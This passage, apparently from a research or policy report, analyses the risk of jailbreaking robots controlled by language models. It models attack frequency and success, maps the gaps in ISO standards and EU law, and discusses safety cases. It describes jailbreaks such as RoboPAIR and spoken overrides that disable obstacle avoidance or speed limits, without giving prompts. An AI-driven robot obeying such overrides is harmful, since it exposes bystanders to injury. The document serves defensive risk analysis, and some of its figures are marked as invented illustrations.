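One alternative to a single number is to give each input a range. If q could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% and a anywhere from 2.5% to 92.3%, with b still at 0.1%, total harm per session would lie between 0.10% and 1.02%. Hostile sessions could account for between 0.25% and 90% of that harm, so the company needs better estimates of q and a before it can say which problem is bigger.

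Murray and colleagues use a more refined version of this method for cyberattacks. Experts give a best estimate and a confidence interval for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from the resulting distributions to produce a distribution of total risk. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Estimates of the total damage from cybercrime are also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

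Another approach is to estimate risk separately for each type of attacker. Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. The table applies this approach to the 1,000 hostile sessions in a million. All the inputs are invented except the 1.3% for direct requests and the 92.3% for RoboPAIR.

| Attacker | Sessions | Chance of harm | Harmful sessions | Average damage | Total damage |
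|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious visitor who asks plainly | 900 | 1.3% | 12 | $50 | $600 |
| Prankster | 90 | 30% | 27 | $500 | $13,500 |
| Criminal with a prepared jailbreak | 10 | 92.3% | 9 | $20,000 | $185,000 |

The overall value of a is now 4.8%, even though one group succeeds 92.3% of the time. Criminals account for 1% of the hostile sessions but 93% of the damage. A company that averaged the groups together might spend its money on discouraging curious visitors, which would lower q a lot but barely reduce the damage.

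Scenarios also have gaps. Murray and colleagues did not model defenders' reactions in as much detail as attackers' methods, and they point out that an entirely new kind of attack has no past frequency to start from. Criminal jailbreaks of household robots have this problem, because nobody has years of data on them.

### Worst cases

A company that doesn't trust its attack tests can assume that every hostile session succeeds. Setting a to 100% raises the original robot's estimate only from 0.19% to 0.20%. This accounts for attacks that the testers missed, but the estimate still requires a value for q and ignores any attacks that a guardrail would block.

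Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the situations the defender considers possible. In their example, an attacker can carry out attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both.

The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work, as someone with an offline copy of a robot's software can by testing a jailbreak before using it. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

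| Defence | Attacker can't test | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Strong against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can't test anything, attack B is the obvious choice and the defender should concentrate on it. But a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can test does better to protect moderately against both. Planning for the worst case often means accepting a worse result in other cases, here 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker couldn't test.

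For some robots, a company can limit the worst case without estimating q or a, for example by using motors too weak to break a bone. That limit holds no matter who gives the instructions, although the robot could still carry something dangerous.

### The effort an attack needs

Measuring how much work an attack takes may be easier than guessing how many people will attempt it. Vehicle security standards already rate attacks partly by effort, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate yearly risk from effort for a chat assistant.

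In one method, a paid team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each success takes. Experts estimate how much time real attackers would be willing to spend and how their chance of causing harm grows with that time. The safeguards delay every step by the time needed to get around them, so some attackers give up before they succeed. The yearly risk is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success.

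Suppose finding a working jailbreak for a robot takes three hours, and only 2% of hostile users would spend that long. Jailbreaks could then succeed in at most 2% of hostile cases. Once someone posts the prompt, a jailbreak takes only a minute, and nearly every hostile user is willing to try it. Measuring effort therefore lets evaluators see the danger of a published jailbreak in advance, which an attack success rate doesn't.

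Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all of an assistant's safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer who could respond within one month had time to fix the problem or restrict access. The delay exists because they consider only large-scale harms that take an attacker at least two weeks of work. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt such harms.

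Neither assumption suits a robot. A person with a working prompt can make the robot push someone down the stairs within a minute, and a published prompt would probably raise the share of hostile use. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that happen quickly. A month's delay in blocking a published jailbreak would be far too long for robots, since even a day could mean more than 1,800 harmful sessions in the 10,000-robot fleet.

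## Foreseeable misuse and the divide between safety and security standards

Whether a manufacturer has to plan for jailbreaks depends partly on which rules cover them. Engineers traditionally separate safety, which deals with accidental harm such as a robot arm slipping, from security, which deals with intentional harm such as a hacker steering a robot into someone.

A spoken jailbreak doesn't fit clearly under either safety or security standards. It doesn't look like a break-in, because the speaker uses the microphone as the designer intended, steals no password and changes no software. But the speaker may mean harm, so it isn't an accident either. If safety engineers leave jailbreaks to security colleagues, who look only for unauthorised access, nobody may test for them.

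Feng and colleagues point out that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and that failures of either often have the same consequences on robots. An attacker's laser and an accidental reflection can cause the same error in a distance sensor and lead to the same collision.

### What ISO 12100 counts as misuse

ISO 12100 is the basic international standard for designing safe machines, and more specific standards build on it. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the designer" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This definition depends on what people are likely to do, whatever their motives.

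The latest draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), gives examples of foreseeable misuse such as the behaviour of children, taking the path of least resistance, and pressure to keep a machine running. It excludes illegal or hard-to-predict misuse from the risk assessment, but requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety. The 2024 draft only recommended this, in a note. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) lists publication for April 2027.

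Dividing misuse by whether it is legal can give awkward results. Persuading a robot to sit in a shop doorway may be legal, while persuading it to sit in front of a fire exit may be an offence. The designer would then have to consider the first prank but could leave out the more dangerous one, unless it counts as a cyber threat.

A jailbreak might count as a cybersecurity attack under the draft, which defines cybersecurity as protecting a machine's control system against "unauthorized access or attack" and mentions "misdirection of the intended function" in a note. A stranger who jailbreaks a robot that listens to everyone has misdirected it without gaining unauthorised access. But the protective measures listed in the draft include controlling remote access, isolating networks and locking ports, none of which would stop someone from talking to the robot.

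The draft also treats a security breach as a new way to trigger existing hazards, not as a source of new ones. This works for a factory press, which can crush a hand whether a worker or a hacker starts it. It works less well for a household robot, because an attacker can choose a task the designer never assessed, such as setting a cup of bleach in front of a child.

Both editions define harm as physical injury or damage to health, and exclude damage to property and domestic animals. By this definition, a robot that pours bleach into a fish tank or closes a microwave door on a cat causes no harm.

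### Robots, road vehicles and the AI Act

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, builds on ISO 12100's approach to risk and, since its 2025 edition, includes cybersecurity requirements for attacks that could affect safety. ISO 13482 applies the same approach to personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk. Its 2014 edition covers foreseeable misuse more than attackers, and its revision extends to service robots more broadly. A designer using either standard still has to decide whether a jailbreak is misuse, an attack or neither.

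ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies the side of a white lorry as sky. A jailbroken robot is similar in that its motors, sensors and software all work. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much. But it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate changes to how the vehicle operates, the latter of which it calls "feature abuse".

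The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse more broadly. The definition covers misuse that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interactions with other systems, and it has no exception for illegal acts. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess the risks of such misuse. They must also make their systems resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A jailbreak could fall under either duty.

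These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

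The Omnibus made a bigger change for robots by moving machinery to a different part of the Act. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Even then, some language-model-controlled robots may escape these requirements. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product also needs assessment by an outside body. Machines that always need outside assessment include those with self-evolving, machine-learned systems "ensuring safety functions". A manufacturer could argue that its language model only chooses errands, while conventional software ensures safety.

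Under the Omnibus, an AI system also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people. A model that obeys a harmful order is probably malfunctioning, since the developer meant it to refuse, but this is debatable. Even if it is a malfunction, that alone would not require an outside assessor.

### Rules written for attackers

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how carmakers should manage cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition for approving new vehicle types. Its list of threats includes people who are tricked into helping an attacker, a kind of user that safety standards rarely cover. Most pavement delivery robots fall outside both, because they aren't approved as road vehicles.

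IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate ones by people with simple means and little motivation. Levels 3 and 4 assume attackers with more skill, money and motivation. Someone who reads a jailbreak aloud from a website would probably fall under level 2.

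The series also requires systems to check the form and content of inputs that directly affect what they do. A strict reader could apply this to spoken instructions, but the requirement suits temperature settings much better, because software can easily reject a setting of 9,000 degrees, while a jailbreak may consist entirely of acceptable words.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a device or network, including most robots on sale. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broad enough to include a model's tendency to obey disguised orders, although no regulator appears to have ruled on this. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours. The main secure-design duties begin on December 11, 2027.

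The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, so robots sold today still fall under the older Machinery Directive. The new law requires "protection against corruption". RISE's *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity* explains that safety-relevant connection components, software and data must be protected against accidental or deliberate corruption, and that the machine must record interventions in its software.

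A jailbreak doesn't fit the term "corruption" well, because it leaves the robot's software and stored data unchanged. It fits much better under the Regulation's requirement that control systems withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording doesn't depend on whether the attempt arrives through a cable or a microphone, so it is probably the clearest duty in any of these instruments to resist spoken jailbreaks.

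Manufacturers will get limited help in meeting it. A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to support the corruption requirement and parts of the control-system requirement. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says the standard is in its final voting phase. DIN's *Safety of Machinery* lists malicious corruption of hardware, software and data within the standard's scope. But CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) excludes the safety of control systems, which leaves little room for guidance on what a language model should refuse.

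The table compares the scope and status of these instruments. The ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though following a recognised standard is often the easiest way to comply with the law.

| Instrument | What it covers | Deliberate misuse | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | All machinery | Draft excludes illegal misuse but includes cyber threats | 2010 edition current, revision listed for April 2027 |
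| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Cyberattacks that affect safety | 2025 edition |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Mainly predictable misuse | 2014 edition, with a broader revision |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Excludes cyber threats and feature abuse | 2022 edition |
| EU AI Act | AI systems | Included for high-risk systems | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Cyberattacks | 2021 edition |
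| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of road vehicles | Cyberattacks | In the EU, binding for all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Included, graded by attacker | Series in use |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products | Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Reporting since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machinery | Foreseeable misuse, corruption and malicious attempts by third parties | Applies from January 20, 2027 |

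### Rating an attack by how feasible it is

Safety engineers often estimate how frequently something will go wrong, but the frequency of attacks is difficult to estimate. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts instead rate how feasible an attack is and combine that rating with the severity of the possible damage to people's safety, finances and privacy and to the vehicle's operation.

One method the standard suggests adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. More points mean a harder attack. On the standard's example scale, a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

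The table applies this scale to a robot jailbreak. The points come from the standard's examples, but the level in each row is a judgement.

| What the attack needs | Finding a new jailbreak | Using a published one |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the robot | Restricted information: 3 | Public information: 0 |
| Opportunity to reach the robot | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
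| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |

Publishing a jailbreak prompt raises the rating even if no one has yet used the prompt on a robot in public. Robots like those in the 2024 experiments would probably have received a high rating from the start, because a generic hand-written template worked on them nearly every time.

Another method in the same standard could produce the opposite result. It rates an attack by how remote the attacker can be, with network attacks rated highest and attacks that need physical access rated lowest. Speech doesn't fit these categories well, but an analyst might rate it low or very low because the speaker has to stand near the robot. That rating would be a mistake for a robot that works around strangers all day.

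A feasibility rating also can't replace an estimate of the hostile share. Making a robot insult its owner may be as easy as making it trip a pedestrian, but far more people may want to make it insult someone. A manufacturer can use the rating to decide what to fix first, but to predict the number of injuries it also needs some idea of how many people will try.

### A teenager, an intruder and a worker

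Suppose a teenager talks a delivery robot into parking across a doorway. Under ISO 12100, the designer should consider children's predictable behaviour, which includes giving a robot silly orders to show off to friends. The assessment would cover the risk of someone falling over the robot or being unable to leave during a fire, but not the nuisance to a shop that loses an hour's customers.

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation strengthens this duty by requiring manufacturers to design machines to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. That requirement applies if the teenager is only joking, and the clause on malicious third parties applies if the teenager wants to trap someone. The manufacturer would therefore have a duty whatever the teenager's motive.

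None of these instruments appears to set a maximum attack success rate for spoken instructions or to specify how many tries a tester should allow, so it is unclear how well the robot has to resist. One manufacturer could try ten old prompts, another could pay a skilled team to attack its robot for a month, and both could claim to comply.

Suppose instead that an intruder sends the same robot to the same doorway through a flaw in its Bluetooth connection. All the security rules were written for this kind of attack. The Machinery Regulation will require protection for connections that could create a hazard, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require secure design and fixes for known flaws. In a factory, IEC 62443 would call for checks on who is connecting and what they may do.

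The main gap here is timing. The Cyber Resilience Act's design duties will generally not apply to robots placed on the market before December 11, 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. A robot bought this winter could still be working in 2032. The reporting duty does cover older products, so the authorities may learn about an attack on a robot that didn't have to meet the design duties.

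The worker's case is different because the worker wants the robot to do its ordinary job, only faster. Colleagues in a warehouse have discovered a phrase that makes a robot ignore its speed limit, and the worker uses it near the end of a shift. The ISO 12100 draft requires designers to consider why people might defeat a protective measure. Its first example, a measure that slows down production, matches the worker's motive almost exactly.

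The draft also requires designers to identify safety functions that aren't separated from a machine's other functions, and to determine who can access them. A speed limit in the system prompt isn't separated, because anyone who can talk to the model can try to change it, whereas a limit in the low-level controller would hold whatever the worker said. The Go2's obstacle avoidance, which researchers switched off by voice, would have failed this check.

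A manufacturer might still miss the problem by treating the limit as a way to keep the robot running smoothly. If nobody labels the limit as a safety function, the strict requirements for such functions in ISO 10218 and related standards may never be applied. The manufacturer can avoid this by asking what would happen if the robot exceeded the limit, rather than what the limit was originally for.

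Security rules are less useful against the worker, who is allowed to be in the building and give the robot tasks. Permissions could stop ordinary staff from changing speeds. But the Cyber Resilience Act requires an exploited vulnerability to be reported only if a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission. A tired worker is unlikely to count as malicious, so the phrase could spread through dozens of warehouses without triggering a report.

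The largest gap is misuse by a malicious owner, which none of these cases cover. An abusive partner who jailbreaks a household robot to frighten or injure someone may be acting illegally, which would put the misuse outside the draft of ISO 12100. The abuser is also an authorised user, so there may be no unauthorised access, and an owner is not obviously a "third party" under the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer's general duty to prevent dangerous abnormal use may still apply, but only if domestic abuse counts as readily predictable, which it should, given how common it is.

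### Whether published jailbreaks are foreseeable

Once someone posts a working jailbreak prompt for a popular robot, other people will predictably try it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require instructions to include warnings, where appropriate, about misuse that experience has shown might occur. A prompt with a million views is good evidence that people might misuse the robot in that way.

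ISO's draft, which covers machines in general, warns that a lack of accidents should not lead designers to presume a low risk. This warning applies to a manufacturer who argues that nobody has been hurt yet. The draft also tells designers to consider the most severe harm that could realistically result from each hazard, even if the probability is not high.

The best legal precedent, though unrelated to robots, is an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers systems whose provider could foresee this result and lacks adequate safeguards. According to the EU's explanation of the ban, providers must take into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of those safeguards if it needs no significant technical modification. The explanation lists refusal training and prompt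 guardrails as possible safeguards.

Lawmakers have accepted that getting around a model's refusals can be foreseeable misuse, because rewording a request requires no technical modification. Their rule covers only two kinds of material, though the same argument would seem to apply to a robot that can push someone down the stairs. A manufacturer's lawyer could argue that lawmakers included circumvention in the rule because the ordinary meaning of misuse doesn't cover it.

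Opponents of a broad reading also argue that it would be unfair. A company that sells kitchen knives doesn't have to prevent stabbings, so it would be strange to hold robot makers responsible for every crime a customer could commit with their product. This is a reasonable objection to unlimited responsibility, but the comparison is weak. A knife can't distinguish people from food, whereas the robot's developer has trained it to refuse harmful orders and can test how well that works. A stranger could also make someone else's robot move by talking to it, which isn't possible with a knife.

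A more practical objection is that "published" is a poor boundary. New prompts appear constantly, in many languages, and a manufacturer can't read every forum. If the law treated only published wordings as foreseeable, companies might block those and ignore close variations, which would repeat the weakness of testing against a fixed attack set. It is more sensible to treat the misuse as foreseeable even when the exact words aren't, because a designer can be nearly certain that new prompts will appear.

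A manufacturer normally completes its risk assessment before selling the robot, but a jailbreak may appear a year later. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the Cyber Resilience Act will help, because it will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, usually at least five years.

Fixing a jailbreak vulnerability quickly may conflict with fixing it safely. ISO's draft requires manufacturers to validate remote updates that can affect safety and to inform the people affected before an update begins. A hurried change to the system prompt might block the jailbreak but also make the robot stop while carrying hot soup. But the robots remain open to attack while the manufacturer validates the update. A manufacturer can avoid some of this conflict by validating a restricted mode before the robot goes on sale, such as one that temporarily accepts only simple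 tasks from known users.

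## From a benign pass rate to a claim that a robot is safe to deploy

Suppose a manufacturer runs 5,000 ordinary instructions on its robot, none of them ends in harm, and it then advertises "harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks". The test supports that claim only if several assumptions hold. In industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, engineers state such assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

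In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal beginning of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They criticise AI developers for arguing that a system is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A claim that a robot is safe to deploy has the same weakness if it rests only on a benign pass rate.

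### Five premises

To get from 5,000 clean runs to the brochure's promise, the manufacturer needs five premises:

1. The test instructions, and the situations in which testers gave them, resemble those in use.
2. The people who give the robot instructions are cooperative.
3. Hostile people can't reach the robot, or gain nothing by reaching it.
4. Other protections catch the harmful actions that the language model lets through.
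5. The system tested is the system deployed.

The argument fails if the tests were unrepresentative or the robot has changed since. The other three premises all concern hostile use, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. A robot that only cooperative people can reach needs little protection against jailbreaks, and a robot that strangers can talk to may still be safe if its motors are too weak to hurt anyone. None of the three has to hold completely, as long as together they keep the harm from hostile use small enough.

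After 5,000 clean runs, the manufacturer can be fairly confident that accidents happen in fewer than 0.06% of tasks, which leaves 0.04% of the 0.1% promised in the brochure for harm from hostile use. If every hostile task ended in harm, the promise would hold only while fewer than 1 task in 2,500 was hostile. If other protections stopped nine attacks in ten, the limit would be about 1 in 250.

### Whether the tests match the robot in use

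Engineers have traditionally listed a machine's functions and looked for the hazards in each. *ARGOS* (2026), which describes an automated way to write safety requirements for robots, points out that this fails when users' open-ended instructions determine what the robot does. A manufacturer can make its tests match real use by limiting the robot to a narrow range of tasks, or by drawing test instructions at random from the logs of a supervised trial. Even then, reliability in deployment differs fundamentally from strong performance in controlled evaluations, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a dissertation that cites the experience of driverless cars.

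Part of the difficulty is that a robot can receive a familiar instruction in an unfamiliar situation. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the robot's arm stays well clear of the pitcher, moving the lamp can drag the pitcher onto the floor. They suggest testing such cases in pairs that keep the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same and change only whether the cord connects them.

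An earlier task can also affect a later one. In another of their examples, a robot is wiping up paint and someone interrupts it while it rinses the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is dark and folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint remains, and a record marked "cleaned" may only mean that it started cleaning. If all 5,000 test runs began in a tidy room with the robot's memory cleared, none of them would have included this problem. These thought experiments can't show how often such things happen, but they give good reason to doubt that the tests match use in most homes.

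The robot or its surroundings can also change after the test. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a new camera, a firmware update, a different room layout or a retrained model can invalidate the evidence about a hazard, and the manufacturer then has to examine that hazard again. Aurora develops self-driving trucks, and its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the company tracks the version of all its software and hardware, including the firmware of sensors it buys from others, so that only tested and approved changes reach its trucks.

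A company that rents its robot's language model may find this difficult, because the supplier can change the model. The company can ask the supplier to keep the model fixed, and can repeat the benign and attack tests whenever the model changes.

### What stands between a hostile person and harm

We mostly have to guess whether users are cooperative, because nobody appears to have published how much of the use of any such robot is hostile. The assumption that they are cooperative is most believable where an employer knows everyone who gives instructions and logs what they ask for. Even then, people don't divide neatly into the helpful and the hostile. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from users who test whether a robot will do something slightly unsafe to attackers who plan targeted damage. In between are ordinary users who stumble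 on unsafe behaviour by giving creative instructions that the designers never expected.

Keeping hostile people away from a robot requires locks, logins and secure connections, and testing the language model provides no evidence about these. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* identified ten security flaws across the Go2's whole system, and warns that such flaws can undermine safety even when the model behaves as designed. If a robot takes spoken instructions in a public place, hostile people can instruct it too, so the manufacturer has to show that the robot wouldn't let them do anything they couldn't do without it.

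The manufacturer can check its other protections by listing the most serious hazards and counting how many have a barrier that works without the learned model. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives this as a formula:

coverage = critical hazards with an independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards

A barrier could be a mechanical stop, a certified emergency stop, or a speed or force limit enforced by separate software. Suppose a household robot has 20 critical hazards, 12 of which involve hitting or crushing someone and are all covered by force limits. The other eight include giving medicine to a toddler and leaving a pan on a lit stove, and only the model's judgement prevents them. Coverage is 60%, and a successful jailbreak removes the only protection against those eight. The list of hazards is more useful than the percentage, which counts a bruised shin and a poisoned child equally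 if both are classed as critical.

A barrier doesn't count if the model can switch it off, as it could with the Go2's obstacle avoidance. A barrier that relies on interpreting the scene can also fail when that interpretation is wrong. CORE, a system discussed by Tsai and colleagues, uses camera images to work out where a robot shouldn't go and then keeps it out. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE reliably enforced boundaries that were correct, and the remaining failures came from errors in interpreting the situation or placing the boundary.

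### Four arguments for relying on benign tests

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 needed access to the robot. A manufacturer might defend its robot on the grounds that attacks so far have needed such access. That argument is good for a robot behind a locked door but poor for one in a hospital corridor, where every visitor has the access that the researchers had when they read their finished prompts aloud.

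Attackers also have easier methods. Someone who wants to hurt a person in the same room doesn't need a robot, and someone with technical skill may prefer to exploit a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth connection. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in their safety case for a chat assistant by subtracting the harm that people would have caused without it. A robot maker could do the same, but it would then be claiming that the robot adds little harm to the world, while the claim in its brochure is about the harm that the robot does. A robot that hurts someone in 1 task in 500 could still add little harm, because the attackers might otherwise have used a hammer. The Bluetooth flaw is also a weak defence for a company that left the connection open.

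Low-level limits on speed and force are the best reason for confidence in a robot's safety, because they apply no matter what anyone says to the language model. For a small robot that only carries parcels, such limits might prevent nearly every serious injury. A manufacturer that has tested them deserves credit for it, but the benign pass rate adds nothing to that credit. The limits also can't stop a robot from causing harm that takes little speed or force, such as unlocking a door for a burglar.

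Most harm may come from ordinary error, and this is quite likely for today's robots, which still struggle with tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups, and two of them, dangerous situations and behaviour that conflicts with people's values, can arise without an attacker. It therefore makes sense for a manufacturer to spend most of its testing budget on ordinary use. It should still run attack tests, because a few hundred jailbreak attempts cost little compared with 5,000 benign runs and can reveal a weakness that more benign runs would almost certainly miss.

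### What a 100% attack success rate doesn't show

Conversely, RoboPAIR's perfect scores don't show that a robot on sale is likely to hurt someone. They describe what happens when a person with the researchers' knowledge and access tries to make the robot perform one of seven harmful actions, so they can't show how often anyone will try. A successful attack also wasn't always dangerous.

Aircraft engineers face a similar question when they test propellers against bird strikes, an example Feakins and colleagues mention. A propeller that shatters in every test is unacceptable, but that result doesn't mean most flights will crash, because most flights don't hit a bird. The comparison understates the risk of deploying a robot in one respect, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, while bird strikes are accidental.

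A robot that is easier to attack can still cause less harm overall. Suppose every attack on a warehouse robot works, but only 1 task in 100,000 is hostile. Attacks then cause harm in 0.001% of tasks, a hundredth of the 0.1% the brochure allows. Another robot resists 95% of attacks but works in a shopping centre where children dare each other to misuse it, and 1 task in 40 is hostile. Attacks cause harm in 0.125% of its tasks, which exceeds the brochure's limit even without counting accidents.

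A 100% attack success rate does justify the narrower conclusion that the manufacturer can't count the model's refusals as protection against people with access similar to the attackers'. The manufacturer should remove refusals from the safety case and check whether the rest of the argument still holds. It may well hold for a robot behind a fence, but it probably won't for a humanoid that can open a medicine cabinet.

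A guardrail that lowers the attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety. Sinha and colleagues write that no set of defences can prevent a novel attack from a determined adversary. They also describe red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, as standard practice for AI but "still nascent in robotics". For most robots, the manufacturer therefore has no attack success rate at all.

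### How safety cases handle misuse

Clymer and colleagues' example is the most detailed published guide. Its main claim is that a chat assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain kind of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three smaller claims support this: that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one named route, that the safeguards and the developer's response to new attacks keep that risk below the threshold, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

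Each of these rests on further claims that an outsider could question. The harmful requests in the test have to represent what attackers would ask for. The hired attackers have to be more competent than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and earn more when they succeed. The developer must not train the model on their attacks, except through the same rapid patching that it uses after release. Otherwise the safeguards could end up stopping only the hired attackers. A robot maker that tests only old jailbreak prompts doesn't meet most of these conditions.

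The hired attackers keep working after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that new ways around safeguards will appear and more people will try them, so the developer must measure risk continuously. One option is to pay people who report working jailbreaks.

This design suits robots badly, partly because they can cause harm faster than a company can respond. Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is also hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm or when there are many ways to cause it. A household robot can injure someone in hundreds of ways after a single instruction, so its safety case can't depend mainly on slowing attackers down.

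A claim that a robot is safe to deploy can depend more on what the robot is unable to do than on its benign pass rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, which argues that a model lacks the capability to help with serious harm, from a control case, which argues that protections are good enough. A robot's inability can come from its body. For example, a delivery robot without arms can't pour bleach, however someone words the request. Inability that comes from clumsiness is much less dependable, because the next software update may fix it.

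Safety cases for vehicles already deal with instructions and misuse. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two templates for cars that take instructions from passengers. A developer uses one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones, so they can't make the case for a car that refuses everything. Yu and colleagues applied the templates to SimLingo, a driving model, in nine situations that included overtaking, stopping and reversing. An instruction to reverse, for example, is dangerous if a pedestrian is behind the car.

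The resulting safety claim is limited to one simulator and a car whose only sensor is a camera. The templates sort instructions by how dangerous they are, which works well for careless passengers. To cover a hostile passenger who rewords a refused instruction, a developer would need to add a claim about how many tries the car can withstand.

Aurora divides its safety argument into five claims. One is that its vehicles are acceptably safe in normal operation, and another is that they are acceptably safe in cases of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Because these claims are separate, a good record in normal driving can't make up for missing evidence about misuse. But Aurora's description of misuse varies. Its blog includes "intentional misuse and abuse", while the 2025 report divides foreseeable misuse into users' mistakes and design flaws and covers attackers under cybersecurity.

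That division is workable for a truck because only authorised staff can start a driverless trip, and remote advisers can't steer the vehicle, which follows their suggestions only when it can do so safely. A robot that takes orders from passers-by lacks these restrictions. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them, so a robot maker should at least check that one of the two covers spoken jailbreaks.

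Aurora also writes a different safety case for each use. Its case for trucks with a person on board includes claims about hiring and training that person, which no longer apply when the truck drives alone between Dallas and Houston. A general promise about a robot's tasks likewise needs a separate safety case for each use.

### One promise, rewritten for three places

To judge a promise of "harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks", a buyer needs to know the conditions it covers. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that a safety claim specify the robot, its gripper and sensors, the workspace and the kinds of objects it handles. If the robot takes instructions in ordinary words, the claim should also specify who gives them and how hard someone may try to misuse the robot. The table shows the promise rewritten with these details for three invented robots.

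| | Fenced warehouse | Hospital corridor | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | An arm that packs boxes | A wheeled robot that delivers medicine in a locked drawer | A two-armed humanoid that does chores |
| Users | Trained staff who log in and type | Nurses and pharmacists with badges, though anyone can say "stop" | Everyone in the household and their guests |
| Attackers covered | A worker with a grudge, or someone who writes a misleading label | A visitor who uses speech, signs or recordings | A guest or a child, but not a malicious owner |
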